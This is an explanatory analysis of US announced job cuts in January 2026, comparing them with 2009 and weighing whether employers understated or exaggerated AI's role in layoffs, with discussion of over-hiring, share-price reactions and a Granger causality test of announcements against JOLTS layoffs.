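Adjusting for the number of jobs widens the gap between January 2026 and January 2009. US payrolls had about 134 million jobs in January 2009 and about 159 million in January 2026, so announced cuts equaled about 18 of every 10,000 jobs in 2009 and about 7 in 2026. The January 2026 rate was 38% of the January 2009 rate, while the raw total was 45% of the 2009 total. The adjustment also reduces the increase over January 2023 from 5% to about 3%.

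The wider economy was also very different in January 2009. ADP estimated that private employers cut 522,000 jobs that month (CNNMoney, 2009), whereas it estimated that they added 22,000 in January 2026. In mid-January 2009, 4.78 million people were receiving unemployment benefits, the most since government records began in 1967 (24/7 Wall St., *The New Layoff Kings*, 2009). New claims in early December 2026 were the lowest since 1969 (Marketplace, *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow*, 2026).

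But large companies also dominated the count in 2009. 24/7 Wall St. found that thirty companies had announced more than 173,000 cuts by 29 January. The electronics retailer Circuit City was cutting 34,000 jobs, the equipment maker Caterpillar 20,000 and the drug company Pfizer 19,000. These three plans equal 30% of the January 2009 total, compared with 47% for the top three in 2026. The industry figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *January job cuts triple from 2008* (2009) are large enough to include each of these plans.

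Concentration alone is a poor reason to disregard a total. Three companies supplied 30% of the January 2009 figure, yet few people would dismiss it. Circuit City was in liquidation, and Caterpillar expected lower earnings as business slowed worldwide, so their cuts reflected a slump that was also hurting thousands of smaller employers. Concentration is a better reason to disregard the January 2026 total because UPS and Amazon weren't responding to a slump.

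The companies in 2009 also planned to cut larger shares of their workforces. Caterpillar's plan covered about 18% of its workforce and Sprint Nextel's about 14%, according to PBS News Hour's *U.S. Companies Slash More Than 45,000 Jobs* (2009). Dow's 2026 plan was similar, at 13%. Amazon's 16,000 job cuts were about 1% of its workforce, though a much larger share of its office staff.

### Two low starting points

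The headline increases of 118% and 205% are both relative to unusually quiet months. January 2025 had the fewest cuts of any January since 2022, and Andy Challenger called it "relatively quiet" when he released the figures. He expected the quiet to end soon because companies had already made major announcements in the first days of February. Comparing January 2026 with the previous three Januaries is a fairer measure of how unusual it was. Its total was 38% above their average of 78,348 cuts.

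January 2023 was an even more extreme case. Job cuts were up 440% from January 2022, when the total of 19,064 was the lowest the firm had ever recorded for a January.

The 205% increase from December has a similar weakness, because it depends at least as much on December's total as on January's. January cuts were 136% higher than December's in both 2023 and 2024, so a large increase between the two months is common. In January 2009, at the worst point of the recession, cuts rose only 45%, because employers had already announced 166,348 the month before.

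### The case for taking the total seriously

December was quiet, but employers announced 259,948 cuts in the fourth quarter of 2025, the most for any fourth quarter since 2008 and 71% more than a year earlier, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026). From October through January, they announced 368,383 cuts, compared with 257,272 in the same months of 2022–23, 199,470 in 2023–24 and 201,911 in 2024–25. The 2025–26 total was 43% above the highest of the previous three, while the January figure alone was 5% above the highest of the previous three Januaries.

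UPS and Amazon were also prominent in those months. Their October and January plans add up to 108,000 cuts, or 29% of the four-month total. Fanzeres (2025) reported that Verizon led the cuts in November. UPS and Amazon probably don't explain all of the high total, because without them the winter of 2025–26 still comes to about 260,400 cuts, slightly more than the full total for 2022–23, including its largest plans.

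The fourth-quarter figure probably includes some double counting. UPS's figure of 48,000 job cuts covered all of 2025, including the 20,000 it announced in April, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas seems to have already counted that month. Subtracting those 20,000 lowers the fourth-quarter total to about 240,000, which would still be the highest since 2008.

A more basic reply is that large companies' decisions are part of the economy. A driver who leaves UPS competes for the same jobs as one who leaves a small haulage firm, and a town that loses a parcel hub loses the wages whatever other employers do. UPS's plans also appeared in the count in April and October 2025 and again in January, too often to be a fluke. These plans belong in any total meant to show how many jobs employers intend to eliminate.

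The largest companies' cuts should be excluded, or at least given less weight, when the question is how other employers are faring. Andy Challenger was addressing that question when he inferred a general lack of optimism from the total.

*Last Week in Review* (2026), from the data provider Econoday, warned against putting too much weight on a single month but called the January increase "worrisome". This position was reasonable in early February, when nobody could tell whether the increase was the start of a trend or just the result of several large announcements in the same week.

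### What February and March added

Announced cuts fell 55% in February, to 48,307. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026), the total for the first two months was the lowest since 2022 but the fifth-highest since 2009. Transportation, the industry with the most announced cuts in January, had 459 in February. Michigan's total fell from 19,714 to 431.

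Employers announced 217,362 job cuts in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest first-quarter total since 2022, according to Trading Economics' *Job Cuts in the US Fall Sharply in February* (2026). The total for the first quarter of 2025 was more than twice as high, at 497,052, but 279,445 of those cuts were in government, mostly at federal agencies. All other employers announced 217,607, almost exactly the 2026 total.

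Employers outside government therefore announced no more cuts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but they announced them sooner. January accounted for half of the quarter's cuts, compared with 23% of the nongovernment cuts in the first quarter of 2025.

Including the high fourth quarter, employers announced 477,310 cuts from October 2025 through March 2026, 12% more than in the same six months of 2022–23. The increase is about 8% without the 20,000 UPS jobs that were probably counted twice.

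## The view that AI drove more cuts than employers said

Employers cited AI for 7,624 of January's cuts, or 7%. Amazon's plan alone covered more than twice as many jobs, so that share is much too low if AI was the main reason for the plan.

In July 2025, Andy Challenger had already told CFO Dive that some companies avoid tying layoffs to AI because they "don't want press on it". The same month, Bradford (2025), writing for the human resources association SHRM, said in *Quick Hits in AI News* that labor disruption from AI "is likely larger than it looks". She pointed readers to a CNBC article about how few companies openly linked job cuts to AI, which OODA Loop also summarized in *In recent layoffs, AI’s role may be bigger*.

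People who hold this view argue that employers benefit from not mentioning AI. An interviewee told Fortune (2024) that IBM had been public about AI and jobs and "got beaten up pretty bad", so other companies decided to shrink without announcing it. An employer can avoid the subject without lying, because "restructuring" accurately describes almost any reorganization, and the firm that compiles the count relies on what employers say in public.

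Later figures give the argument some support. AI's share of announced cuts rose from 7% in January to 26% in April and 40% in May, according to CFO Dive (2026). AI tools were improving quickly, but large companies take months to plan a layoff, so part of the increase may have come from employers becoming more willing to cite AI. If so, some employers probably left AI out of their stated reasons in January. But a few very large plans can also change the monthly share substantially, as Dow's did in January.

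A Duke University survey of finance chiefs implied about 502,000 AI-related cuts in 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (2026). That is more than five times January's pace of announced AI-related cuts, but the survey figure would also include unannounced cuts.

### How AI can lead to job cuts

AI most simply leads to job cuts by doing work that employees did, though it can also lead to cuts without doing any of their work. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI had helped reduce the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026). Customer support suits replacement by AI because a company can count the questions a chatbot resolves. If the chatbot resolves half of them, and the rest are no harder than before,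 the company needs about half as many support staff.

Replacing workers with AI doesn't always reduce a company's headcount. IBM's chief executive said in May 2025 that AI chatbots had replaced 200 human resources employees, but IBM's total headcount had gone up because it was investing elsewhere. Replacement can also go wrong. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, but by mid-2025 it had slowed its AI-driven job cuts after concluding that they had gone too far.

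#### Cutting before AI can do the work

Other companies cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported this from a survey of executives. Of the 1,006 who answered, 21% said their companies had already made large reductions in anticipation of AI, according to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*. Only 2% reported large reductions tied to AI their companies had put in place, according to the consumer site Cheapism.

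In these cases, managers estimate what the tools will save and cut a corresponding number of positions. The remaining employees then find out whether the tools are good enough. If they aren't, the company has to hire again, ask more of the people it kept or accept worse results.

Dow is the closest example in the January count. It expected to be paying for its AI and automation program into 2027, so much of the new technology was presumably not yet running when the company chose how many jobs to cut.

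Some later plans were for much further in the future. Andy Challenger said consumer products makers and insurers were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans" in November 2026 (*November layoffs highest in years, report says*, Inland News Today, 2026, republished from The Hill). He was probably referring in part to Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030. Nobody can know in 2026 how much of that work AI will be able to do by then.

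#### Moving payroll money to AI

A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI. In the release for April 2026, Andy Challenger said technology companies were often citing "AI spend and innovation". He added that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. Technology companies announced 33,361 of that month's 83,387 cuts.

Oracle, which sells business software and computing power, cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 because of increased investment in AI, according to The Irish Times (2026). One former employee said the company had pressured staff to use AI and was "using us to train something" that would eventually replace them. If she was right, Oracle was freeing money for AI and also cutting jobs it expected AI to take over.

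Meta is a clearer case of a company shifting money from staff to AI. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the company planned to lay off as much as 20% of its workforce, and it had committed $600 billion to building data centers and recruiting AI researchers. A University of Sydney article (2026) argued that AI wasn't replacing these workers yet and that they were "subsidising the AI bet" their employer was making.

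Experts gave Fortune (2025) a similar explanation for layoffs at big technology companies, including about 15,000 at Microsoft in May and July 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that AI was writing 20% to 30% of the company's code, so AI may also have replaced some workers there.

#### Removing layers of management

Middle managers spend much of their time assigning work, checking it and passing information between senior managers and staff. If AI lets three people finish a project that used to take ten, managers have less to coordinate, and a company can give each one more projects or remove a level of management.

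The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave roughly this explanation in May 2026, when it cut about 700 jobs, or 14% of its workforce. Brian Armstrong, its chief executive, told employees that engineers using AI were finishing in days work that had taken a team weeks, and that non-technical teams were now producing working code. He planned to rebuild the company around smaller, "AI-native" teams. The departing employees presumably included managers and people whose work AI now did.

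### Amazon's forecasts and explanations

Amazon is the best test of whether employers left AI out of their stated reasons for job cuts, because its chief executive had predicted that AI would shrink the office workforce. In a June 2025 memo published by Amazon, Andy Jassy told employees that the company had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications. He expected Amazon to need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, with efficiency gains from AI set to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years. Edwards (2025) reports that he repeated the message on CNBC soon afterwards, saying AI would automate routine jobs and create new ones in advanced technology.

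Four months after the memo, Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and said Amazon needed a leaner organization with fewer layers, according to Axios' *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025).

Jassy gave investors a different account two days later. He said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and not really financially driven either, as reported in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He blamed culture, meaning that years of fast growth had left the company with too many people and layers.

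Galetti didn't mention AI in the January memo and presented the 16,000 cuts as the rest of the same reorganization. Jassy's October explanation presumably covers both rounds, then, and it matches Andy Challenger's judgment that over-hiring and excess layers mattered more than AI.

#### Reasons to doubt the company

The best evidence against Amazon's explanation is Jassy's memo. He wrote in June that he would keep taking steps to help the company move faster and give employees more ownership, and that "AI will be a substantial catalyst here". In January, Galetti used nearly the same language about ownership and speed. A reader of both messages could reasonably conclude that Amazon was "reducing layers" to prepare for AI.

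Jassy's forecast also weakened the case for keeping surplus staff. A company might put up with too many managers for a year or two if it expects to grow into its workforce, but it has little reason to wait if it expects to need fewer office workers. AI could therefore have affected the timing and size of the cuts even if over-hiring had created the surplus.

A simpler suspicion is that Amazon cut jobs because it needed the money. The Washington Examiner took this view in its headline, *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*. Amazon expected capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026). Even if each of the 16,000 jobs cost $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, cutting them all would save $4.8 billion a year, or 2.4%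 of that spending. The savings might still help Amazon protect its profits while it builds data centers.

#### Reasons to believe it

Amazon's growth is some evidence of over-hiring, but weaker evidence than its total headcount suggests. Its workforce grew from 798,000 in 2019 to 1.5 million in June 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*. Only about 350,000 of those employees worked in corporate operations, so at least half of the growth must have been elsewhere, mostly in warehouses. The two rounds of cuts equaled about 9% of the corporate staff, a plausible reduction after several years of fast hiring.

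Amazon also had a commercial reason to credit AI. It sells AI services to other companies, and could have promoted them by saying its own software had made 16,000 jobs unnecessary. It didn't make that claim in January. Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, reported that another round in December 2026 affected fewer than 1,000 employees. Amazon again said AI wasn't the reason, according to Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*.

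Challenger is probably right about the main cause of the January cuts. But given what Jassy had written seven months earlier, it's hard to believe that AI had no influence.

### How high the January share could go

A small change in judgment about Amazon can move 16,000 job cuts into or out of the AI category. The table shows how much January's AI share depends on such choices.

| Cuts counted as AI | Number | Share of January total |
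|---|---|---|
| Published AI figure without Dow | about 3,100 | 3% |
| Published AI figure | 7,624 | 7% |
| Published figure plus half of Amazon's cuts | 15,624 | 14% |
| Published figure plus all of Amazon's cuts | 23,624 | 22% |
| Published figure plus all restructuring and cost-cutting | 31,500 | 29% |

The 3% figure assumes that the firm counted all of Dow's cuts under AI and that Dow's losses were the real reason for them. Challenger said in April that chemical companies mainly cited AI but that foreign competition was also causing cuts.

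The 22% figure is right only if AI was the main reason for all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts. In that case, Jassy's October denial was false or stopped being true within three months, even though Galetti described the January cuts as unfinished work from the same reorganization. Over-hiring must also have been a minor factor. Even at 22%, AI would have been the third most common reason for January's cuts, behind contract loss and market and economic conditions.

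Amazon's cuts were also worldwide. If a quarter of them were abroad and all the other cuts in the count were in the United States, AI's share of the US cuts would be 19% instead of 22%.

The 29% figure assumes the same of every employer that said it was restructuring or saving money. Counting both Amazon and UPS, which was automating its buildings, would raise AI's share to about half of the January total. But this would attribute UPS's decision to carry fewer Amazon parcels to AI and treat all warehouse automation as AI.

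These figures all exclude positions that employers leave empty. The interviewee who described the reaction to IBM expected many companies to shrink by slowing their hiring, and 29% of the executives in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey said they were hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI. AI could therefore reduce employment a good deal even if it caused exactly 7% of January's announced cuts.

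### Problems with the argument

A total of all job cuts connected to AI combines different kinds of evidence. Cuts made because a chatbot has taken over half of a support department's work show something about what AI can do. If a company lays off staff to pay for data centers, the layoffs show only that its executives would rather spend the money on AI, and they could be wrong about the technology.

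If AI fell short of expectations, companies that had cut jobs too early would need to hire again, and those that had moved money to AI might restore some of their old budgets. A support department whose chatbot worked well would probably stay small. So even if Amazon cut jobs partly to pay for AI, a 22% share wouldn't mean that AI could already do the work of 16,000 office employees.

The claim is also hard to refute. If an employer cites AI, its cuts count as AI cuts. If it doesn't mention AI, a supporter of the claim can say it is hiding the cause, and if it denies that AI was responsible, the supporter can dismiss the denial as public relations.

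In the summer of 2026, several companies issued careful denials that AI was behind their job cuts, Axios reported. Microsoft said AI wasn't replacing the 4,800 roles it was cutting but was changing how work gets done. The online marketplace Etsy said AI hadn't driven its 220 cuts but was changing the skills it needed, and a spokesperson said the company had chosen this wording to acknowledge "those two truths". Patreon, which collects payments for artists and writers, made a similar distinction about its 20% staff cut. People on either side of the argument can cite part of each statement.

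Employers' incentives don't show whether they understated AI's role either, because investors and employees hear the same statements. In February, Andy Challenger thought the market was rewarding companies that mentioned AI. If that was already true in January, some employers had a reason to exaggerate its role. By August he was warning that a reputation for "working hard to replace employees with software" could damage a company.

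A better test is whether the employer can say which work has changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labor data company Lightcast both say a plan must specify the work AI changes. Salesforce meets this test because Benioff named the department and gave its size before and after. Amazon's January memo does not, because Galetti named no task that AI had taken over and no tool that had made a layer of managers unnecessary.

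AI may have played a part in Amazon's cuts even though they fail the test, but those who want to add them to the total still have to show that it did. Applied strictly, the same test would also exclude some cuts that the January report attributed to AI. Pinterest, for example, said it was moving resources toward AI roles and products, but that statement doesn't show which of the departing employees' work AI could do.

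## The view that AI was an excuse for cuts made for other reasons

In the January release from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Andy Challenger said it was difficult to tell how much AI was affecting layoffs, and that the market seemed to reward companies for mentioning it. If so, some employers had a reason to cite AI even when it had little to do with their cuts, and the firm's 7% figure for the share of cuts due to AI may have been too high.

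Critics use the term "AI washing" for presenting cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. Economists told CBS News that companies could be using AI as a pretext. Andrew Stettner of the National Employment Law Project didn't think companies were cutting jobs "because they know AI can replace workers", though he thought they were investing in AI.

### The arguments of early 2026

The research firm Oxford Economics made this case on 7 January, before UPS, Amazon or Dow had announced their January cuts. Its *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) accepted anecdotal evidence that AI was already eliminating some jobs, but found no sign that companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale. According to Lichtenberg's *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026), the firm suspected that some employers were trying to "dress up layoffs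 as a good news story".

Executives have an incentive to attribute job cuts to AI. An executive who blames weak demand tells investors that sales are poor and may get worse, and one who blames past over-hiring admits to an expensive mistake. Saying that AI will do the work leads investors to expect lower costs and to believe that management is keeping up with technology. Oxford Economics therefore thought the AI figures were more likely too high than too low, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI’s Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*.

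Employers may also cite AI to avoid blaming tariffs, which would mean criticizing the president's policy. *50,000 Workers Were Told AI Took Their Jobs. Was It Really ‘AI-Washing’?* (Small, 2026) listed this motive alongside pandemic over-hiring and missed financial targets. Employers cited AI for seven times as many cuts as tariffs in 2025, and for 26 times as many in January. Economists had trouble reconciling the 2025 figures, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, and one called the AI explanation "implausible" because the technology was so new. However, the gap between the AI and tariff figures is weak evidence of concealment, because employers probably attribute most tariff-related cuts to market and economic conditions.

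Oxford Economics also proposed a test based on productivity. If AI were replacing labor at scale, output per worker should be growing faster, but its growth had recently slowed. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Forrester, made a similar point that month (Çıtak 2026, *Forrester analyst*).

This is a good argument against mass replacement, but it can't show whether employers were honest about the cuts they attributed to AI. Those cuts came to about 55,000 in 2025, or 0.03% of US jobs. Even if AI had taken over all of those jobs with no loss of output, national productivity would have risen by only about 0.03%, far too little to notice.

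Forrester reported in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* (2026), released on 13 January, that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no "mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles". Gownder and his team asked whether such companies had a system running at scale that could replace the affected jobs. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*.

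Forrester expected automation and AI to eliminate 6% of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. But it predicted that employers would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that companies that seemed to be replacing workers with AI often said only that they expected AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he said. For example, the chief executive of the computer maker HP told investors in November 2025 that the company saw "a significant opportunity to embed AI", and HP expected to eliminate up to 6,000 jobs over several years as a result, according to the Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?*.

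In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said there was "some AI washing where people are blaming AI for layoffs" they would have made anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. He said AI was also displacing some workers, but he didn't know the percentages. He expected that displacement to grow, according to Capacity (2026). OpenAI benefits when employers believe AI can do valuable work, so Altman had a commercial reason not to dismiss their claims that AI led to layoffs. He also had a reason to play those claims down, because few companies want to be blamed for other companies' layoffs.

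### What counts as AI washing

Altman and Forrester used different definitions of AI washing. Altman's remark implies that it means blaming AI for cuts the employer would have made anyway. Forrester defines it as attributing "financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation".

Forrester's definition of AI washing covers some employers who were merely too optimistic about AI, as well as those who used it as an excuse. For example, a profitable company might lay off 500 people because it sincerely expects software to do their work next year. This isn't AI washing by Altman's test, because the company would otherwise have kept them, but it could be by Forrester's definition, since the software isn't ready and the aim is to save money.

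The difference between Forrester's definition and Altman's test matters for Dow, which probably accounted for more than half of January's AI-attributed cuts. Dow was losing money and expected to keep paying for its AI and automation program into 2027, so its plan fits Forrester's definition fairly well. Whether it meets Altman's test is less clear, because Dow would very likely have cut many of the 4,500 jobs anyway, but perhaps not all of them.

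### How much of the 7% could be left

The Irish Times reported that the design-software maker Autodesk also announced 1,000 job losses in January, mostly in sales, and said it was redirecting investment toward AI. If Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed those cuts to AI, along with all of Dow's and Pinterest's, the three companies account for about 82% of the January AI total.

| Employer | AI-attributed cuts | How AI came into the plan | Rival explanation |
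|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | about 4,500 | Part of a program to raise earnings | Heavy losses and weak demand |
| Autodesk | about 1,000 | Investment moving toward AI | None reported |
| Pinterest | under 780 | Resources moving to AI roles and products | Advertisers choosing other platforms |
| Not identified | at least about 1,340 | Unknown | Unknown |

A commentator at Prof G Media, a business media company, attributed Pinterest's layoffs to advertisers choosing Meta and TikTok instead, largely because Meta was using AI so well. If so, AI contributed to the layoffs by helping a competitor.

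None of the three companies justified its cuts mainly by naming work that AI had already taken over. Excluding their cuts leaves about 1,340 attributed to AI, or 1.2% of the January total. Applying Gownder's "nine out of 10" to all 7,624 AI-attributed cuts would leave about 760, or 0.7%, but this is only a rough illustration because he was counting companies, not jobs, and didn't choose them from the January list.

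A skeptic can reasonably put AI's share of the cuts at about 1% by counting only those where AI had already taken over the work. The firm's AI category is much broader and has, since at least 2024, included cuts made to free up money for AI. Pinterest and Autodesk could have described their plans accurately even if their cuts don't meet the stricter standard.

### Over-hiring and higher interest rates

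The most common rival explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic. In 2021, technology companies had plenty of venture capital and outbid each other for staff, according to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*. Then the market shrank, and the growth they had planned for didn't come. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group told the site that there was "never enough demand to justify" the hiring, and that companies were now happy to shed people "with AI as the façade".

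Higher interest rates also gave companies a reason to cut jobs. The Federal Reserve kept its main rate near zero until March 2022 and had raised it above 5% by mid-2023. When borrowing is cheap, a company can hire for a project that may take years to earn anything. At higher rates, the project costs more to finance and investors become less willing to wait for profits, so laying off the people hired for it is an obvious way to save money.

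Amazon is a good example of the over-hiring. Its workforce had nearly doubled since 2019, though most of the growth was outside its offices. It linked its October 2025 cuts to AI, at least in its first announcement.

Over-hiring seems to explain Amazon's 16,000 cuts much better than Dow's 4,500. But Amazon didn't cite AI in January, so its cuts were probably not in the AI category, while Dow's probably were. Dow had falling sales and plants to close in Europe, which were more pressing problems than over-hiring in 2021. For most of the 7% of cuts attributed to AI, weak demand is a better alternative explanation than over-hiring.

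The timing also makes it harder to blame the 2026 layoffs on over-hiring during the pandemic. Technology companies led the job cuts in January 2023, when many were already correcting their pandemic hiring, so the surplus would have had to last another three years. Companies may have hoped to grow into it, or found managers harder to remove than recruiters. They may also have stopped waiting because of AI.

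AI adoption and pandemic overhiring are hard to separate as causes of layoffs because they often affect the same companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that in the technology sector, deeper AI adoption is concentrated in larger firms, and suggested that hiring during the pandemic may have strengthened this pattern. If the companies that expanded most also adopted the most AI, either cause could explain their later layoffs.

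Goldman Sachs analysts found more direct evidence of financial pressure when they compared companies that had recently announced layoffs with similar companies in the same industries. Capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the companies announcing layoffs, and profits had grown more slowly, according to Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*. Many of these companies had given reassuring reasons for the layoffs, such as restructuring driven by automation, but the analysts thought the real reason might be the need to offset rising interest costs and falling profitability.

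Interest costs can keep rising after the Federal Reserve starts to lower rates, as it had by then, because a company that borrowed cheaply in 2021 pays more when it replaces the loan. But some of the debt and capital spending may have been for AI. If a company borrows to build data centers and then cuts staff to cover the interest, its motive is financial, but AI is still part of the cause.

### What happened to share prices

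If the market rewards companies for mentioning AI, their shares should do well after cuts they attribute to AI, and some did. Shares in the payments company Block jumped after it cut about 4,000 people in February 2026, nearly half of its workforce according to a CNBC headline cited in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). The Irish Times reported that shares in the network equipment maker Cisco also rose significantly after it announced cuts.

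Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), he reported that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and that the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases.

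Goldman Sachs found that shares in companies that gave reassuring reasons for their layoffs fell by an average of 2%, and shares in those that cited restructuring fell further. The analysts concluded that investors didn't believe the explanations, Clifford reported. The findings were public before the end of 2025, so executives preparing January announcements had some warning that attributing cuts to technology might not help.

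Later share-price results over longer periods also look bad, but they're harder to interpret. A Financial Times analysis, which The Irish Times republished in August 2026, found that fewer than half of AI-related job cuts in the previous year were followed by a higher share price the next day. Over the 30 trading days after the announcement, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. But many were software companies, and investors had been selling software shares that year because they feared competition from AI, so some would probably have fallen behind the index without announcing layoffs.

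CNBC followed 23 large companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, shares in 13 of them were trading an average of about 25% below their price on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). The Taiwanese site TechNews, in *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), treated the same figures as a sign that investors had stopped believing in AI cost-cutting.

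The falls in share price are weak evidence, because if each share had an even chance of falling, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The 23 also include Nike, whose shares fell about 35%, and its share price probably depends more on shoe sales than on its use of AI.

Since there was no general reward, Challenger's remark looks wrong about what investors usually did, though it may still be right about what executives expected. Cappelli described companies that had earlier announced "phantom layoffs" they never carried out, because markets tended to welcome job cuts. Their shares stopped rising once investors realized this. Executives in 2026 could also have been slow to learn that investors weren't generally rewarding cuts, particularly after seeing what happened to Block. But Block's example can't explain January's announcements, which came a month earlier.

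A fairer test would compare AI-attributed cuts with similar cuts that companies blamed on poor sales or bad planning. A share price that fell 2% after a company cited AI might have fallen 6% if the company had admitted to poor sales. None of these analyses makes that comparison, so the incentive that Oxford Economics described could be real even though the average reward was close to zero.

### The case for believing employers

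If citing AI were an easy way to please investors, more companies would have done it. Employers gave other reasons for 93% of January's cuts. UPS and Amazon could both plausibly have blamed AI, since UPS was automating its buildings and Amazon's chief executive had predicted that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. Neither made AI the main explanation for its cuts, which together totaled 46,000, six times the number that all employers attributed to AI.

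Citing AI as the reason for layoffs also has drawbacks for employers. Ma and his colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than reviews overall. Fortune reported that companies whose staff felt better about AI also tended to be more productive. Ma concluded that AI layoffs damage morale and cancel out some of the gains from AI. Poor company performance could partly explain the negative attitudes, since employees at a struggling company may resent everything it introduces. Even so, an executive who needs staff to use AI has good reason not to present it as their replacement. An employer may also want to avoid questions from politicians who are worried about jobs.

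These pressures could make the 7% too low even if some of the companies counted in it exaggerated AI's role. One employer might attribute cuts to AI when weak sales made them necessary, while another might call cuts to its support staff restructuring when a chatbot led to them. Both kinds of error probably occurred in January, and they may not cancel out.

The skeptics' evidence also goes out of date quickly. Gownder's "nine out of 10" figure applied to the systems companies had around the start of 2026, and AI tools became far more capable during the year. When Block made its cuts, its co-founder Jack Dorsey said a much smaller team using the company's tools could "do more and do it better". Kate Leggett, another Forrester analyst, told the Financial Times that boards were increasingly ordering managers to automate "vast swathes" of customer service jobs.

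AI tools had improved, but people still disagreed about whether AI explained the cuts. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute said he had seen no compelling evidence that the companies announcing these layoffs were automating much work. He thought many of them wanted to impress investors. In October, Elena Magrini of the labor data company Lightcast told Human Resources Director that claims of mass replacement didn't match the labor data.

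According to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026), Forrester put the share of employers who regretted cutting jobs for AI at 55%, and expected them to fill many of the jobs again abroad or at lower wages. If a company planned all along to replace its staff with cheaper workers, AI was an excuse. But regret suggests that many employers had wrongly believed AI could do the work, which is different from AI washing.

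AI progress during 2026 makes some employers' bets on AI look more reasonable, especially at a company like Dow, which had until 2027 to put its new systems in place. But that progress isn't evidence of what an employer knew in January.

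## Whether announced cuts were followed by more layoffs

If the January total was a warning, layoffs across the economy should have risen in the following months, but not necessarily if it mostly reflected a few large plans. On the day of the release, Axios' *The jobs market is starting to show hard-to-ignore cracks* (2026) grouped the total with falling job openings and rising unemployment claims as signs of a possible pickup in layoffs. By early December, ten months of official data were available to check whether layoffs had risen.

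### Chinn's test

In Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026), Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used past data to examine whether announced job cuts rise before the layoffs that employers report in JOLTS.

He seasonally adjusted the announced cuts himself to match the JOLTS series, then compared quarterly totals. He left out the pandemic, which was sensible because many employers closed in spring 2020 with no time to announce cuts first, and a few extreme quarters could have dominated the result.

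Chinn found it hard to tell from a chart which series moved first. The unadjusted figures looked more suggestive, but he thought using them would be "kind of cheating" because announcements are so seasonal. He therefore ran a Granger causality test, which compares two ways of forecasting. The first predicts layoffs in a quarter, $L_t$, from layoffs in earlier quarters:

$L_t = a + b_1 L_{t-1} + \dots + b_k L_{t-k} + \text{error}$

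The second adds the cuts announced in earlier quarters, $A$:

$L_t = a + b_1 L_{t-1} + \dots + b_k L_{t-k} + c_1 A_{t-1} + \dots + c_k A_{t-k} + \text{error}$

If past announcements add nothing, every $c$ is really zero, and the second equation fits better only by luck. Chinn rejected that possibility at the 1% level, meaning luck alone would produce a result this strong less than 1% of the time. He concluded that "we should expect rising layoffs going into 2026".

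His data ended with 2025, so January's 108,435 cuts played no part in the test. Announcements had already risen sharply in the fourth quarter.

### What the test can't show

Despite its name, a Granger causality test only measures whether one series helps predict another. A slump might lead large companies to announce cuts in one quarter and small companies to lay people off in the next. Announced cuts would then help predict layoffs at the small companies without causing any of them.

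The test also doesn't show how large the effect is, since a small but consistent effect can be statistically significant at the 1% level. Chinn published no coefficients and no numerical forecast, so readers can check only the direction of his prediction.

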